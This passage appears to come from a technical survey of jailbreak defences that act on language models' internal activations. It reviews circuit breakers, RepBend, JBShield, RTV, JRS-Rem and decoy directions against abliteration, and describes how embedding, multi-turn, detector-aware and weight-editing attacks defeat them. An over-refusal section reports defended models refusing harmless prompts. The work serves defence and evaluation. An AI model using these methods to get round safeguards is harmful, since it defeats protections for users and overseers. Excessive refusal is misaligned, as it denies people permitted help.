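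They first replaced the optimiser and gave the search a better starting point, which raised the ASR from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama 3 without using more compute. They then generated 20 answers during each attack and counted the attack as a success if any answer was harmful. The ASR by that measure was 100% on both models. They had not tuned the attack's settings.

This attacker has to feed vectors into the model in place of words. Hosted chatbots accept only text, so the attacker needs a copy of the model to run. Schwinn and Geisler therefore consider the attack unrealistically strong for proprietary systems and relevant mainly to open-weight models, but useful for checking robustness claims about both.

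Their result refutes the original claim about embedding attacks but does not show that rerouting has no effect. The same attack also reached 100% on three undefended models, so it cannot measure how much protection is left. The figures of 57.2% and 51.7% are more informative, but Schwinn and Geisler did not report the matching figures for undefended models.

It is also unclear how useful the successful answers were. Schwinn and Geisler used the *HarmBench* judge, checked 20 answers by hand and found one false success. They also found three missed successes among 20 answers that the judge had rejected. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) ran a different embedding attack on the released Llama 3 model. For each of 41 requests, they took the worst result for the defence from six versions of the attack. The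 ASR was 90% with the *HarmBench* judge but 29% with StrongREJECT, which grades how harmful the whole answer is. For the undefended model, the figures were 100% and 90%.

Simko and colleagues attribute the gap to answers that start out harmful and then turn into nonsense, which the *HarmBench* judge tends to accept. A circuit breaker that activates late should produce answers like these. Some of the answers counted in the earlier re-test's 100% may therefore have been of little use, although the hand checks suggest that many were real successes.

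### Text attacks with other objectives

Within days of the models' release, the research group Confirm Labs published *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, which tested attacks that search for a prompt and then need only that prompt. The group first changed the response opening that the search aims for. The defence resisted the standard compliant openings but was "moderately vulnerable" to a different one. This finding comes from a single request, so it shows that such openings exist but not how often they work.

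Confirm Labs found a much larger weakness with an attack guided by activations. The attack makes a more compliant copy of the model, then searches for prompt text that brings the defended model's activations close to the copy's. It broke the defended model easily, even when the prompt had to read as fluent text. Rerouting had disrupted the activations that used to accompany harmful answers, but a prompt could still put the model in a state where it complied. An attack that targets internal states directly can search for such a state without knowing which words the reply will start with.

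*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) replaced GCG's objective of eliciting a fixed opening with one that rewards whatever harmful answers the model tends to give. On 200 *HarmBench* requests, this raised GCG's ASR against the rerouted Llama 3 from 2% to 23%. The defence was the same and the suffixes were not longer, so most of the defence's apparent robustness to GCG came from the attack's objective. Simko and colleagues ran the new attack on 80 requests and measured an ASR of 13.8% with the *HarmBench* judge and 3.8% with StrongREJECT. They note that the successful answers often begin to stutter and become mostly unusable.

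Attacks in ordinary language do better, as Wang and colleagues showed with their attacker against a defender with circuit breakers. Two later studies of adaptive attacks, *The Attacker Moves Second* and the work on Indirect Harm Optimization, also test attacks on circuit breakers.

### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn attacks, in which the attacker sends one message. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced testers to hold whole conversations with defended models. Up to three testers worked on each of 240 *HarmBench* requests, for at most 30 minutes each, and human reviewers and GPT-4o checked the results.

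The testers succeeded on 70.4% of requests to Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 8B that combines circuit breakers with other methods. In Zou and colleagues' tests, every text-only attack had a 0% success rate against Cygnet. The testers also succeeded more often against Cygnet than against the simpler rerouted model, whereas automated attacks had succeeded less often against Cygnet. Across all the defences tested, more than 90% of the successful attacks took more than one turn.

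This approach also works when automated. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and moves towards the harmful request by referring back to the model's answers. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) used a second language model to run Crescendo on ten harmful goals. It succeeded in 54.2% of attempts on the rerouted Llama 3, only slightly less often than on the original model. The rate is approximate because the judging model's verdicts sometimes differed from the researchers'.

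To find out why, Bullwinkel and colleagues carried out five successful attacks by hand and examined the final answers. They trained a classifier to tell harmful from harmless text using the model's activations, and it was right 99.9% of the time on single-turn examples. They then gave the model the same final answer with different amounts of the conversation before it. The classifier usually labelled much more of the answer as harmful when the model saw only the last question than when it also saw even one earlier exchange. With the full conversation, the answer's activations were closer to those of harmless text. When the researchers replaced the conversation with the plain harmful request, the same answer's activations shifted back towards those of harmful text.

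This undermines the assumption that a harmful answer has a representation independent of the attack. The words were identical, so the difference came from the context. Putting the whole exchange into a single prompt gave nearly the same results, so the conversation format wasn't the cause. Rerouting trained on isolated harmful answers may not activate when earlier turns make the content look like history or fiction.

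Five conversations are a small sample. The classifier was trained only on single-turn text, so some of the shift may come from applying it to longer contexts. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test whether moving the activations back would stop the attack. Still, their explanation accounts for why Crescendo often succeeds and why prefilling, which leaves the harmful request in the prompt, rarely does.

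### Over-refusal

Confirm Labs also found that the rerouted Llama 3 refused 38.5% of prompts in a sample from OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words, compared with 4% for the original model. Commercial models of the time refused between 1.5% and 9% of the same prompts. This result is consistent with the 6.2% that Zou and colleagues reported for WildChat, because very few ordinary requests sound dangerous. For the same reason, WildChat was a poor test for detecting these mistaken refusals.

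It also complicates the robustness results, since part of the improvement may come from refusing anything that looks suspicious rather than from broken representations.

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) also found the over-refusal in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, which introduces RepBend, a successor to rerouting. They counted how often models answered harmless prompts.

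| Llama 3 8B | XSTest | WildJailbreak, harmless prompts | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 92.0% | 34.0% |
| Rerouted, released version | 85.8% | 52.4% | 8.0% |
| Rerouted, retrained by Yousefpour and colleagues | 84.4% | 89.2% | 8.6% |
| RepBend | 84.1% | 89.2% | 3.1% |

The released model was trained on XSTest data and did no worse than the original on that test, but it answered far fewer prompts from WildJailbreak, which was not in its training data. Yousefpour and colleagues' retrained version had almost the same ASR without this drop, so over-refusal seems to depend more on which harmless text is used in training than on the rerouting loss. However, their training data included other WildJailbreak prompts, which gave their version an advantage on that test similar to the released model's on XSTest.

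### What a higher cost is worth

One reader of the Confirm Labs findings objected that finding a working opening for one request is poor evidence of how much harder attacks have become. Making GCG need four times as many runs per success would be a very strong result for circuit breakers, in the reader's view, even if every model could still be broken eventually. Confirm Labs replied that the working opening was only the fourth they had tried.

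Figures from Simko and colleagues suggest that circuit breakers raised the computation needed per successful REINFORCE attack by a factor of roughly four to eleven. Each run took about 2 hours on a graphics processor. By the *HarmBench* judge, the attack succeeded on 52.5% of requests to the original Llama 3 and 13.8% to the rerouted one, which gives about 4 hours of computation per success without the defence and 15 with it. By StrongREJECT, the rates were 40.0% and 3.8%, or about 5 hours and 53 hours, though the last figure is based on only three successes.

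Attacks that rely on repeated tries provide another measure. Best-of-N jailbreaking makes random changes to a prompt until one works, and its success after N attempts roughly follows

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

where a and b depend on the model. A defence that raises a while leaving b alone multiplies the attempts needed by a fixed factor. Lowering b does more, because the factor then grows as the attacker demands a higher success rate. To halve −log(ASR), for example, an attacker needs about 10 times as many attempts if b is 0.3, and 16 times as many if b is 0.25. Hughes, one of the researchers who developed Best-of-N, said that circuit breaking "changes the exponent a bit" compared with the original Llama 3. By contrast, he said, adversarial training against prompts filled with many examples of compliance had not changed the slope of the corresponding curve. He took this as some evidence that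 circuit breakers do more than add a fixed factor.

The argument about effort is sound but limited, because an attacker will use the easiest attack that works. Crescendo succeeded nearly as often against the rerouted model as against the original, so the defence added very little protection against that attack. Li and colleagues' testers needed an average of 13.9 minutes for each successful attack on the rerouted Llama 3, compared with 17.3 minutes for a model trained with LAT. These averages show that a skilled person can defeat rerouting in less than 15 minutes, but not how much time the defence added, because they leave out failed attempts and there was no undefended model for comparison.

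Much of the attacker's work also needs to be done only once. Working out that a different objective succeeds takes expertise, but Schwinn and Geisler published their code, and anyone with the weights can reuse it. A fourfold increase in effort helps most to protect a hosted service, which can limit attempts and suspend accounts. It helps much less with an open-weight model, since an attacker can run searches in private for as long as they like or retrain the model.

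### RepBend and triplet training

Later methods tried to give harmful activations a definite destination as well as moving them away from their old one. RepBend adds up four terms:

L = ½‖v_s‖ − α‖v_u‖ − βS + γK

Here v_s is the change in activations on safe text, which training keeps small, and v_u is the change on harmful text, which training makes large. S is the average cosine similarity between the new activations on different harmful prompts. Raising S makes these activations more alike, which should lead to consistent refusals instead of random text. K measures how much the model's output probabilities have changed on harmless prompts, and α, β and γ weight the terms.

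Yousefpour and colleagues reported an average attack success rate of 3.1% on Llama 3 over eight attacks, including 3.3% for an embedding attack. Simko and colleagues independently tested the released model with their own embedding attacks and got 73% by the *HarmBench* judge and 39% by StrongREJECT. As with circuit breakers, a stronger embedding attack greatly reduced the apparent robustness.

RepBend is also hard to train. The second term has no limit, so the loss can keep falling as harmful activations move further away, and developers have to stop training at the right moment. Yousefpour and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sometimes sensitive to its settings. This may explain why Chua and colleagues' rebuilt version refused nearly every safe prompt.

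Simko and colleagues replaced the unlimited term with a triplet loss, which compares two distances:

max(0, d(h′, p) − d(h′, h) + m)

where h and h′ are again the old and new activations on harmful text, p is the average of the new harmful activations in the current batch, and m is a margin. The loss reaches zero once h′ is closer to p than to h by at least m. Suppose that h is (4, 3), h′ is (0, 3), p is (0, 1) and m is 3. The distances are 2 and 4, so the loss is 2 − 4 + 3 = 1, and training continues until the gap between the distances grows from 2 to 3. A similar loss keeps harmless activations near their old positions and away from p. A second version also trains a small attack module inside the network to find harmful activations that resemble harmless ones, much as latent adversarial training does.

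The table gives their results on Llama 3 8B. The last column is accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics.

| Defence | REINFORCE, HarmBench judge | REINFORCE, StrongREJECT | Embedding, HarmBench judge | Embedding, StrongREJECT | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 40.0% | 100% | 90.2% | 75.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 13.8% | 3.8% | 90.2% | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| RepBend | 11.3% | 6.3% | 73.2% | 39.0% | 49.1% |
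| Triplet | 0% | 0% | 65.9% | 12.2% | 74.3% |
| Triplet with attack module | 3.8% | 2.5% | 75.6% | 4.9% | 74.9% |

RepBend's fall on GSM8K is hard to reconcile with Yousefpour and colleagues' own results, in which the average score on eight ability tests, including GSM8K, dropped by only 1.2 points. A 26-point loss on GSM8K would by itself lower that average by more than 3 points. The two groups may have run the test differently, but Simko and colleagues print examples in which the released model fails to answer the questions.

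The ranking of the older defences depends on the details of the attack. As scored by StrongREJECT, one version of the embedding attack succeeded on 20% of requests against RepBend and 2% against circuit breakers, while another succeeded on 2% against RepBend and 12% against circuit breakers. A developer who tried only one version could have concluded that either defence was far better, depending on the version.

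Simko and colleagues also measured how well each defence carries over to disguised text. They translated 159 harmful requests and answers into five languages and randomly changed their capitalisation. For each one, they took the disguised version whose activations the training had moved least and divided that movement by the plain version's. A ratio of 1 would mean that no disguise weakened the effect. The average was 0.63 for circuit breakers, 0.70 for RepBend and 0.80 for triplet training. Training on plain harmful text therefore carries over only partly to these disguises, and bringing harmful activations together seems to help.

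The RepBend and circuit-breaker figures come from released models, so poor retraining can't explain them. The triplet figures come from the defence's developers, who ran the text attacks with standard settings and did not design one against the new loss. They found Mistral 7B more vulnerable than Llama 3, and warn that more attempts or other attacks inside the network might succeed much more often. They also did not test conversations, where circuit breakers had done worst.

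## Correcting or screening activations while the model runs

Circuit breakers, RepBend and the other defences described so far change the model's weights. A developer can instead add code that reads or edits activations while the model processes each prompt. Such a defence often needs only a few dozen example prompts, and the developer can adjust it without retraining the model. Like a separate filter, though, it mainly protects hosted services.

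### Activation Boundary Defense

In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (2024, published at ACL 2025), Gao, Geng and colleagues argued that earlier studies disagreed about how jailbreaks work because they examined too few prompts, typically about 100. They recorded Vicuna 7B's last-token activations on 32,507 prompts, of which 20,000 were harmless, 8,556 were harmful and the rest were jailbreaks of seven kinds. In a two-dimensional projection, the harmful prompts formed a cluster and most jailbreaks lay outside it, often away from the harmless prompts too. On this view, a jailbreak succeeds by moving the activations out of the region where the model recognises harm, in any direction.

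To estimate where that region ends, they pushed the activations of harmful prompts a distance r in a random direction and counted how often the model still refused. It refused more than 99% of the time at r = 0, and the rate fell steeply over a narrow range of r (about 10 to 20 in the first layer). They took the distance where the rate fell fastest as the boundary, and found that this distance was larger in later layers. The boundary is not clean, since in one printed example the model complied at r = 30 but refused again at r = 80.

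The defence does not use this distance directly. It limits each number x in the activation with the formula

x′ = μ + α tanh(β(x − μ))

where μ is the layer's mean value on harmful requests. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so no number can end up further than α from the mean. With μ = 1, α = 2 and β = 0.5, a value of 1.5 becomes 1.49, but a value of 7 becomes 2.99. Gao and colleagues say that the formula leaves values near the mean almost unchanged. That is true only when α times β is close to 1, as it is here.

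An automatic search chooses the layers, the values of α and β, and the share of numbers to limit in each layer. It maximises

0.8 × (share of attacks refused) + 0.2 × (share of layers left alone)

on AdvBench requests with a shared GCG suffix. The search settled mainly on early and middle layers, such as 5 and 12 in Vicuna 7B and 2 and 12 in Llama 2 7B. Gao and colleagues take this as confirmation that jailbreaks do most of their work there. However, the search began with layers 2 and 12 switched on and all others off, so the layers they name for Llama 2 are simply the ones it started from.

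The table gives the share of requests that Vicuna 7B refused in their largest test, which used jailbreaks built from AdvBench.

| Attack | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| GCG, shared suffix | 87.5% | 99.7% |
| GCG, separate suffixes | 5.3% | 98.2% |
| PAIR | 28.2% | 91.5% |
| AdvPrompter | 82.1% | 97.7% |
| COLD-Attack | 59.9% | 98.0% |
| AutoDAN | 2.5% | 20.8% |

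The defence was tuned on a shared suffix and also worked well against separate suffixes, but it barely worked against AutoDAN. The average over the six attacks is 84%, well short of the "over 98%" that Gao and colleagues claim. In a smaller test with 50 requests, Vicuna refused 58% of DeepInception prompts. Llama 2 refused at least 92% of the prompts from every attack, but it had more safety training and already refused 98% of AutoDAN prompts without the defence. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the model's existing safety training.

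Any answer that contained a phrase from a fixed list counted as a refusal. The list includes "As an", which can easily appear in a harmful answer, so the true protection may be weaker than reported.

The defence had little effect on ordinary use. On 1,000 varied instructions, GPT-4o-mini rated Vicuna's answers 3.33 out of 5 with the defence and 3.28 without it, and the time per answer rose by less than 1%. Intention Analysis, which asks the model to work out the purpose of a request before answering, stopped every attack in the smaller test but cut the rating to 2.69. These ratings don't measure over-refusal, because the instructions were not chosen to sound dangerous. Gao and colleagues do not report testing an attack tuned against their defence, so all these results are for attackers who do not know about it.

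### JBShield's two concepts

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) screens each prompt for two signals, which it calls concepts, before correcting any activations. The toxic concept is the main direction in which activations on harmful prompts differ from those on harmless ones, so it closely resembles the refusal direction. The jailbreak concept is the main direction in which activations on jailbreak prompts differ from those on plain harmful ones, which makes it a kind of compliance direction.

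To see what each direction represents, Zhang and colleagues found the words that the model's output layer associates with it. In Mistral 7B, the toxic direction for plain harmful prompts matched words such as "caution" and "warning", and the toxic directions for several kinds of jailbreak matched similar words. The jailbreak direction varied much more between attacks, matching "sure" and "yes" for PAIR, "character" and "persona" for AutoDAN, and "decode" for requests in Base64, a way of encoding text. They say that the direction for GCG also matches words of agreement, but the words they print are mostly fragments with no clear meaning. These results fit the idea that models still detect harm in jailbreak prompts, but give little support to the idea of a single compliance direction shared by all attacks.

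For each concept, the detector uses the layer where the two groups of prompts differ most. Write h for a new prompt's last-token activation at the relevant layer, and v_t and v_j for the toxic and jailbreak directions. The scores are

s_t = cos(h − harmless mean, v_t)

s_j = cos(h − harmful mean, v_j)

JBShield flags a prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds, which Zhang and colleagues set to separate the example prompts as well as possible. Suppose harmless prompts average (1, 2) and harmful ones (5, 2), the toxic direction is (1, 0), the jailbreak direction is (−3, 1), and both scores use the same layer. A prompt at (2, 5) then has a toxic score of 0.32 and a jailbreak score of 0.89, so JBShield would flag it if both thresholds were 0.3.

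After flagging a prompt, JBShield adds a fixed amount of the toxic direction and subtracts a fixed amount of the jailbreak direction. Each amount is the average gap between the two groups of prompts along that direction. In the example, harmful and harmless prompts are 4 apart along the toxic direction, so adding this amount moves the flagged prompt from (2, 5) to (6, 5). The model then writes its own reply, which Zhang and colleagues consider better than a stock refusal because it can respond to the particular request.

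The tests covered nine attacks on five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Detection was 95% accurate on average, and the correction cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. The detector needs about 30 examples of each attack. With 10 examples of PAIR, its accuracy on Mistral was 55%, close to guessing. Accuracy rose to 84% with 30 examples but fell to 79% with 50. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, so the accuracy figures count false alarms but are weak evidence of how the detector handles harmless requests that sound dangerous.

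Zhang and colleagues generated these test prompts using each attack's default settings, so the main results concern an attacker who does not try to get around the defence.

### What happened when the attacker knew the detector

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, point out that the jailbreak direction and its layer are specific to each kind of attack, so the detector depends on the defender knowing which kind is coming. They also report that Zhang and colleagues tried adaptive versions of GCG on Llama 3 8B and found an attack success rate of 0%, but did not describe those attacks in enough detail for anyone to repeat them.

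They ran their own tests on the same model, mostly with 100 *HarmBench* requests. Their attacker could read the model's weights and every part of the detector, including its thresholds, but could only add text to the request. An attack counted as successful if the detector did not flag the prompt and a judging model classified the answer as harmful. They calculated the ASR over the prompts that the search produced, leaving out the few requests for which it produced none.

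An attack that only suppressed the refusal direction had an ASR of 1.0% to 6.1%, depending on the layers it used and the set of requests. It usually stopped the model from refusing, but more than 92% of its prompts still set off the toxic signal, and all of them set off the jailbreak signal. This counts in JBShield's favour, because the detector still picked up signs of harm after refusal had gone, as expected if models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

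When the attacker took the detector into account, the ASR rose to between 40.6% and 53.4%. JBShield flags a prompt only when it detects both signals, so the attacker needed to hide only one. In the strongest setting, the search produced prompts for 88 of the 100 requests, and the detector flagged none of them. The model gave harmful answers to 47 of these prompts. The other 41 failed because the answers were not harmful enough.

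In Derya and Sunar's tests, JBShield's correction reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to between 23.5% and 30.7%. Each half of the correction ran whenever its own signal was active, even if JBShield had not flagged the prompt. Zhang and colleagues describe the correction as running after a prompt is flagged, so under their design it would never have acted on the unflagged prompts.

Recalibrating JBShield did not help. Derya and Sunar rebuilt it with 10 to 50 examples of each prompt type and repeated the attack each time. The ASR without the correction ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%, with no steady improvement as the number of examples grew. The weakness is therefore in the rule that combines the two signals, not in one unlucky choice of thresholds.

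### A detector that reads several layers

Derya and Sunar noticed that their successful attack prompts followed an unusual pattern across the network's layers. Harmless and harmful prompts lay on opposite sides along the refusal direction, but the attack prompts were near zero at layer 18 and drifted towards the harmful side by layer 32. The researchers built Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV) to detect this kind of mismatch.

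For each prompt, RTV measures the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction at three layers and at the last five tokens. This gives a "fingerprint" f of 15 numbers. It compares the fingerprint with those of 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, using the Mahalanobis distance

d(f) = √((f − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − m))

where m is a group's average fingerprint and Σ describes how its 15 numbers normally vary together. The formula measures each deviation against the usual spread. If two numbers vary independently with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, and a prompt is 0.2 away from the average on both, its distance is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2. RTV flags a prompt that is far from both groups. It needs no examples of jailbreaks, but it lets plain harmful requests through and relies on the model to refuse them.

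RTV flagged all 164 prompts that Derya and Sunar had made to defeat JBShield. This is weak evidence of robustness, because nobody had designed those prompts to evade RTV. Derya and Sunar also tested RTV on 50 prompts from each of the nine attacks in the original JBShield tests. RTV caught all the prompts from five attacks, 96% of the handwritten jailbreaks and 88% of the GCG prompts, but only 72% from AutoDAN and 58% from PAIR. PAIR's prompts read like ordinary requests, and their fingerprints resemble those of harmless prompts.

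RTV raised false alarms on about 5% of prompts that were not jailbreaks. With 100 calibration prompts per group, it flagged 7 of 100 Alpaca instructions and 3 of 100 plain harmful requests. The total was exactly 10 in 200 at every calibration size because, in this experiment, Derya and Sunar chose the threshold on the same prompts they used to count false alarms. The rate could be higher on other prompts, and they did not test harmless requests that sound dangerous. When they allowed a false alarm rate of only 1%, RTV caught 81% of the prompts made to defeat JBShield.

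In the adaptive test, the attacker again knew everything about the detector, and the better of two new attacks succeeded on 7 of 100 requests. Derya and Sunar report that it took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield (an average of 514.5 against 39.6). The lower average must leave out the 12 requests for which the earlier search found nothing, since 12 full runs of 600 steps would alone raise it above 70. If those runs count, the new attack took about five times as many steps per request. Because it also succeeded much less often, each success took roughly 30 times as many steps.

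A more serious problem with the 7% is that Derya and Sunar describe both attacks as pushing the fingerprint towards the harmless group, but the objective they print rewards moving it away. This may be a misprint, but when they tried five weights for this part of the objective in a pilot with 20 requests, the smallest worked best, as one would expect if that part was working against the attacker. If the code matches the printed formula, the test shows almost nothing about how RTV would fare against a competent adaptive attack.

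Their explanation of the low figure is also doubtful. They argue that suppressing refusal and imitating a harmless prompt require an attacker to move activations in opposite directions. But the refusal direction is the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, so a harmful prompt that moves away from refusal should move closer to the harmless ones. Matching all 15 numbers at once may still be hard, which would be a better reason to expect some robustness. All the tests used one model, and Derya and Sunar leave open whether RTV would resist an attacker who can feed in vectors instead of text.

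### Removing the shift that an image causes

An image can weaken refusals in models that accept both images and text. On LLaVA 1.5 7B, an open model of this kind, adding a blank image to harmful requests raised the attack success rate by 28 percentage points. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces JRS-Rem, a defence that tries to undo this effect while keeping the rest of what the image conveys.

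They compute a jailbreak direction d at each layer from 50 harmful prompts that the model answered and 50 that it refused. It is the difference between the two average activations, scaled to length 1. Both groups are harmful, so the direction represents how the model responds and not whether the request is dangerous. For each new prompt, JRS-Rem compares the last-token activation h with the activation h₀ that the same text produces without the image. It then computes

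s = (h − h₀) · d

h′ = h − s d

and replaces h with h′ if the cosine similarity between the image's shift and d exceeds 0.2. Suppose that the text alone gives (4, 3), the image moves it to (1, 4), and d is (−1, 0). Then s is 3, the similarity is 0.95, and JRS-Rem moves the activation to (4, 4). This matches the earlier example of restoring the refusal component, except that the target comes from the same request without its image and not from an average over many requests.

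The harmful datasets in the main tests pair each request with several kinds of image. With the hardest kind, a related picture combined with harmful keywords, JRS-Rem cut the ASR on LLaVA from 84.9% to 12.4% on HADES and from 49.8% to 21.9% on RedTeam2K. The choice of direction evidently matters a great deal. Removing an equally large component along a random direction left the HADES figure at 84.2%, and ShiftDC, an earlier defence that removes the part of the image's shift along a direction between harmless and harmful text, only reduced it to 72.9%.

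Wei and colleagues judged whether attacks succeeded by a majority vote of two guard models and a list of refusal phrases, which is more reliable than the list alone. JRS-Rem did less well on LLaVA when the text was harmless and only the image was harmful, leaving an ASR of 35.3% on HADES. This is probably because the text alone gives the model nothing to refuse, so it makes a poor reference point. On two other models, however, the ASR in this setting fell below 10%.

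The defence barely affected performance on ordinary questions. LLaVA's scores on two tests of questions about images, ScienceQA and MME, did not change, and its score on a third, MM-Vet, fell from 32.1 to 31.6. The largest drop on ScienceQA across six models was 1.5 points. Because these tests contain ordinary questions, the defence could still make models refuse harmless requests that sound alarming. It also has less room to improve recent models. Qwen3-VL 8B complied with only 2.4% of the HADES requests without any defence, and 0.9% with this one.

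### Unseen categories and informed attackers

Wei and colleagues tested whether the direction depends on the kind of harm used to compute it. They built a separate direction from each of the five categories in HADES and used each one to defend LLaVA against the other four categories. For each category, the middle column of the table gives the lowest and highest ASR among the four directions built from the other categories.

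| Category attacked | No defence | Direction from another category | Direction from all of HADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to animals | 76.7% | 3.8–6.4% | 4.0% |
| Financial harm | 90.7% | 19.8–25.4% | 23.3% |
| Privacy | 85.3% | 10.9–13.8% | 11.3% |
| Self-harm | 80.0% | 7.6–10.6% | 8.7% |
| Violence | 92.0% | 13.0–15.2% | 14.0% |

A direction computed from a different category of harm than the attack's worked about as well as one computed from the whole dataset. Directions from two other datasets performed within 1.7 percentage points of the original in every test. Refusal and compliance therefore seem to differ similarly across these kinds of harm, at least on LLaVA, so a defender does not need examples of every category to compute a useful direction. By contrast, circuit breakers trained only on cybercrime failed to stop most misinformation attacks.

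Success on unseen categories is good evidence that the defence transfers, but the attacks in these tests were not designed to evade it. An attacker who knows the direction can look for an image that makes the model comply while shifting its activations only slightly along that direction, and these tests do not show how hard that is.

In a separate test on 100 HADES examples, Wei and colleagues gave an attacker full access to LLaVA and to JRS-Rem's directions, threshold and correction rule. The attacker optimised a single patch that covered the top quarter of every image. A patch made without knowledge of the defence succeeded on 79% of requests to the undefended model and 12% with JRS-Rem running. Three versions that took the defence into account succeeded on 14%, 6% and 12%. Wei and colleagues conclude that knowing the defence gave the attacker only a limited advantage.

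The patch was probably too weak for that conclusion. Without any patch, the same kind of images succeeded 84.9% of the time on the undefended model and 12.4% of the time with JRS-Rem, so the optimised patch seems to have added nothing in either case. One patch also had to work for all 100 requests, whereas a real attacker could optimise an image for each request. The test rules out one easy way around JRS-Rem on one model, but it doesn't show how well the defence would resist a strong attacker who knows about it.

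An attacker could also put the jailbreak in the text. JRS-Rem removes only what the image adds, so if the text alone makes the model comply, the activation JRS-Rem uses as a reference is compromised too. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not defend against text-only jailbreaks and suggest that later work could correct activations along the same direction when there is no image.

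## Hiding the refusal direction in open-weight models

People who download a model can delete any code that corrects its activations, and they can also remove its refusals without searching for a jailbreak prompt. They estimate the refusal direction from a few hundred harmful and harmless prompts and remove it from the weights, a method called abliteration. The edit applies to every later request, and anyone can copy the edited model. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) cites a 2025 audit by Sokhansanj that found more than 8,600 public models with modified safety behaviour and tens of millions of downloads between them. The abliterated models complied with roughly 74% to 80% of unsafe prompts.

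The weight edit works only if the difference in means points along something that refusal depends on. A defender can therefore leave refusal as it is and try to make the attacker's estimate wrong or useless. This may not hinder text attacks such as GCG and PAIR, which look for words that make the model comply and don't need to know the direction. Conversely, a model that resists every known jailbreak prompt may lose its refusals to a single weight edit. The defender also gets only one attempt, because nobody can recall or update downloaded copies.

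### Longer refusals

Ordinary refusals are short and similar, so the activation pattern they produce is easy to isolate. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) tried to spread that pattern over a longer response by training models to answer a harmful request with a neutral overview of the topic, then an explicit refusal, then a short ethical reason. The training set had 10,000 examples, of which 5,711 were ordinary instructions with helpful answers.

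All three trained models refused every harmful test request before abliteration. The table shows the results afterwards, including scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Refused after abliteration | Coherent answers | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 92.7% | 89.1% | 46.4% | 41.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 90.9% | 98.7% | 65.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 96.7% | 96.2% | 59.6% | 54.4% |

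Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, gives the comparison with ordinary models, whose refusals fell by 70% to 80% under the same attack.

One plausible reason for the difference is that attackers usually measure the direction at the end of the prompt, when the trained model is about to begin an overview. The overview starts much like a helpful answer, so harmful and harmless prompts should look more alike at that point. An attacker who knew about the new format could measure elsewhere, but Abu Shairah and colleagues did not test such an attack. They also counted refusals rather than harmful content, so a reply that gave away something useful in its overview could still count as a refusal.

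Such limited testing is common. Brugere and colleagues surveyed how earlier developers had evaluated their own defences, and the table shows part of their survey. ART trains models to keep refusing under ablation, much as ReFAT does, and AMRA replaces the refusal signal with random substitutes.

| Defence | Abliteration attacks | Other attacks | Rival defences | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended refusals | 1 | None | 0 | 3 |
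| AMRA | 1 | None | 4 | 2 |
| ART | 1 | Prefilling | 2 | 5 |
| ReFAT | 1 | GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN, handwritten jailbreaks | 3 | 3 |
| DeepRefusal | 1 | GCG, CodeAttack, prefilling | 4 | 4 |
| Circuit breakers | 0 | Eight, including GCG, PAIR and prefilling | 1 | 2 |
| LAT | 0 | GCG, other jailbreaks, hidden triggers, recovery of unlearned knowledge | 1 | 3 |

No one had tested a defence against more than one kind of abliteration, and only LAT's developers had repeated their training with different random seeds. The developers of abliteration methods had mostly tested them on undefended models, so a defence and an attack from the same year had usually not been tested against each other.

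### Decoy directions

Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) adds a false signal for the attacker to find. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small units that read the activation along one direction and write a vector back into it. DDO takes a few units that contribute little, makes them read the refusal direction r̂, and has them write along a decoy direction u at right angles to it. For an activation x, such a unit adds

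s β a² σ(βa) u, where a = r̂ · x

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and s and β set the strength. The unit adds almost nothing when a is negative, but when a is large and positive, as it tends to be on harmful prompts, the unit adds a shift that grows with the square of a.

Suppose the model's activations average (5, 2) on harmful prompts and (1, 2) on harmless ones, and the decoy adds 12 to the second number on harmful prompts. The attacker now measures a difference of (4, 12), whose cosine similarity with the true refusal direction (1, 0) is only 0.32. If only the refusal signal of 4 were present, ablating this false direction would leave 3.6 of it.

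But ablation also acts on the decoy. If the decoy always rose in proportion to the refusal signal, removing the direction (4, 12) would erase the whole average gap, including refusal. Squaring helps prevent this because attackers usually ablate many layers at once, so the refusal signal may already have halved, from 4 to 2, by the time it reaches a later layer. A proportional decoy would also halve, and the gap of (2, 6) would still lie exactly along the attacker's direction. A squared decoy would fall to a quarter, giving (2, 3), and ablation would then reduce the refusal signal from 2 to about 0.9 instead of removing it. This probably explains why ablation succeeded 92% of the time against a proportional decoy, which Muhamed and colleagues also tried.

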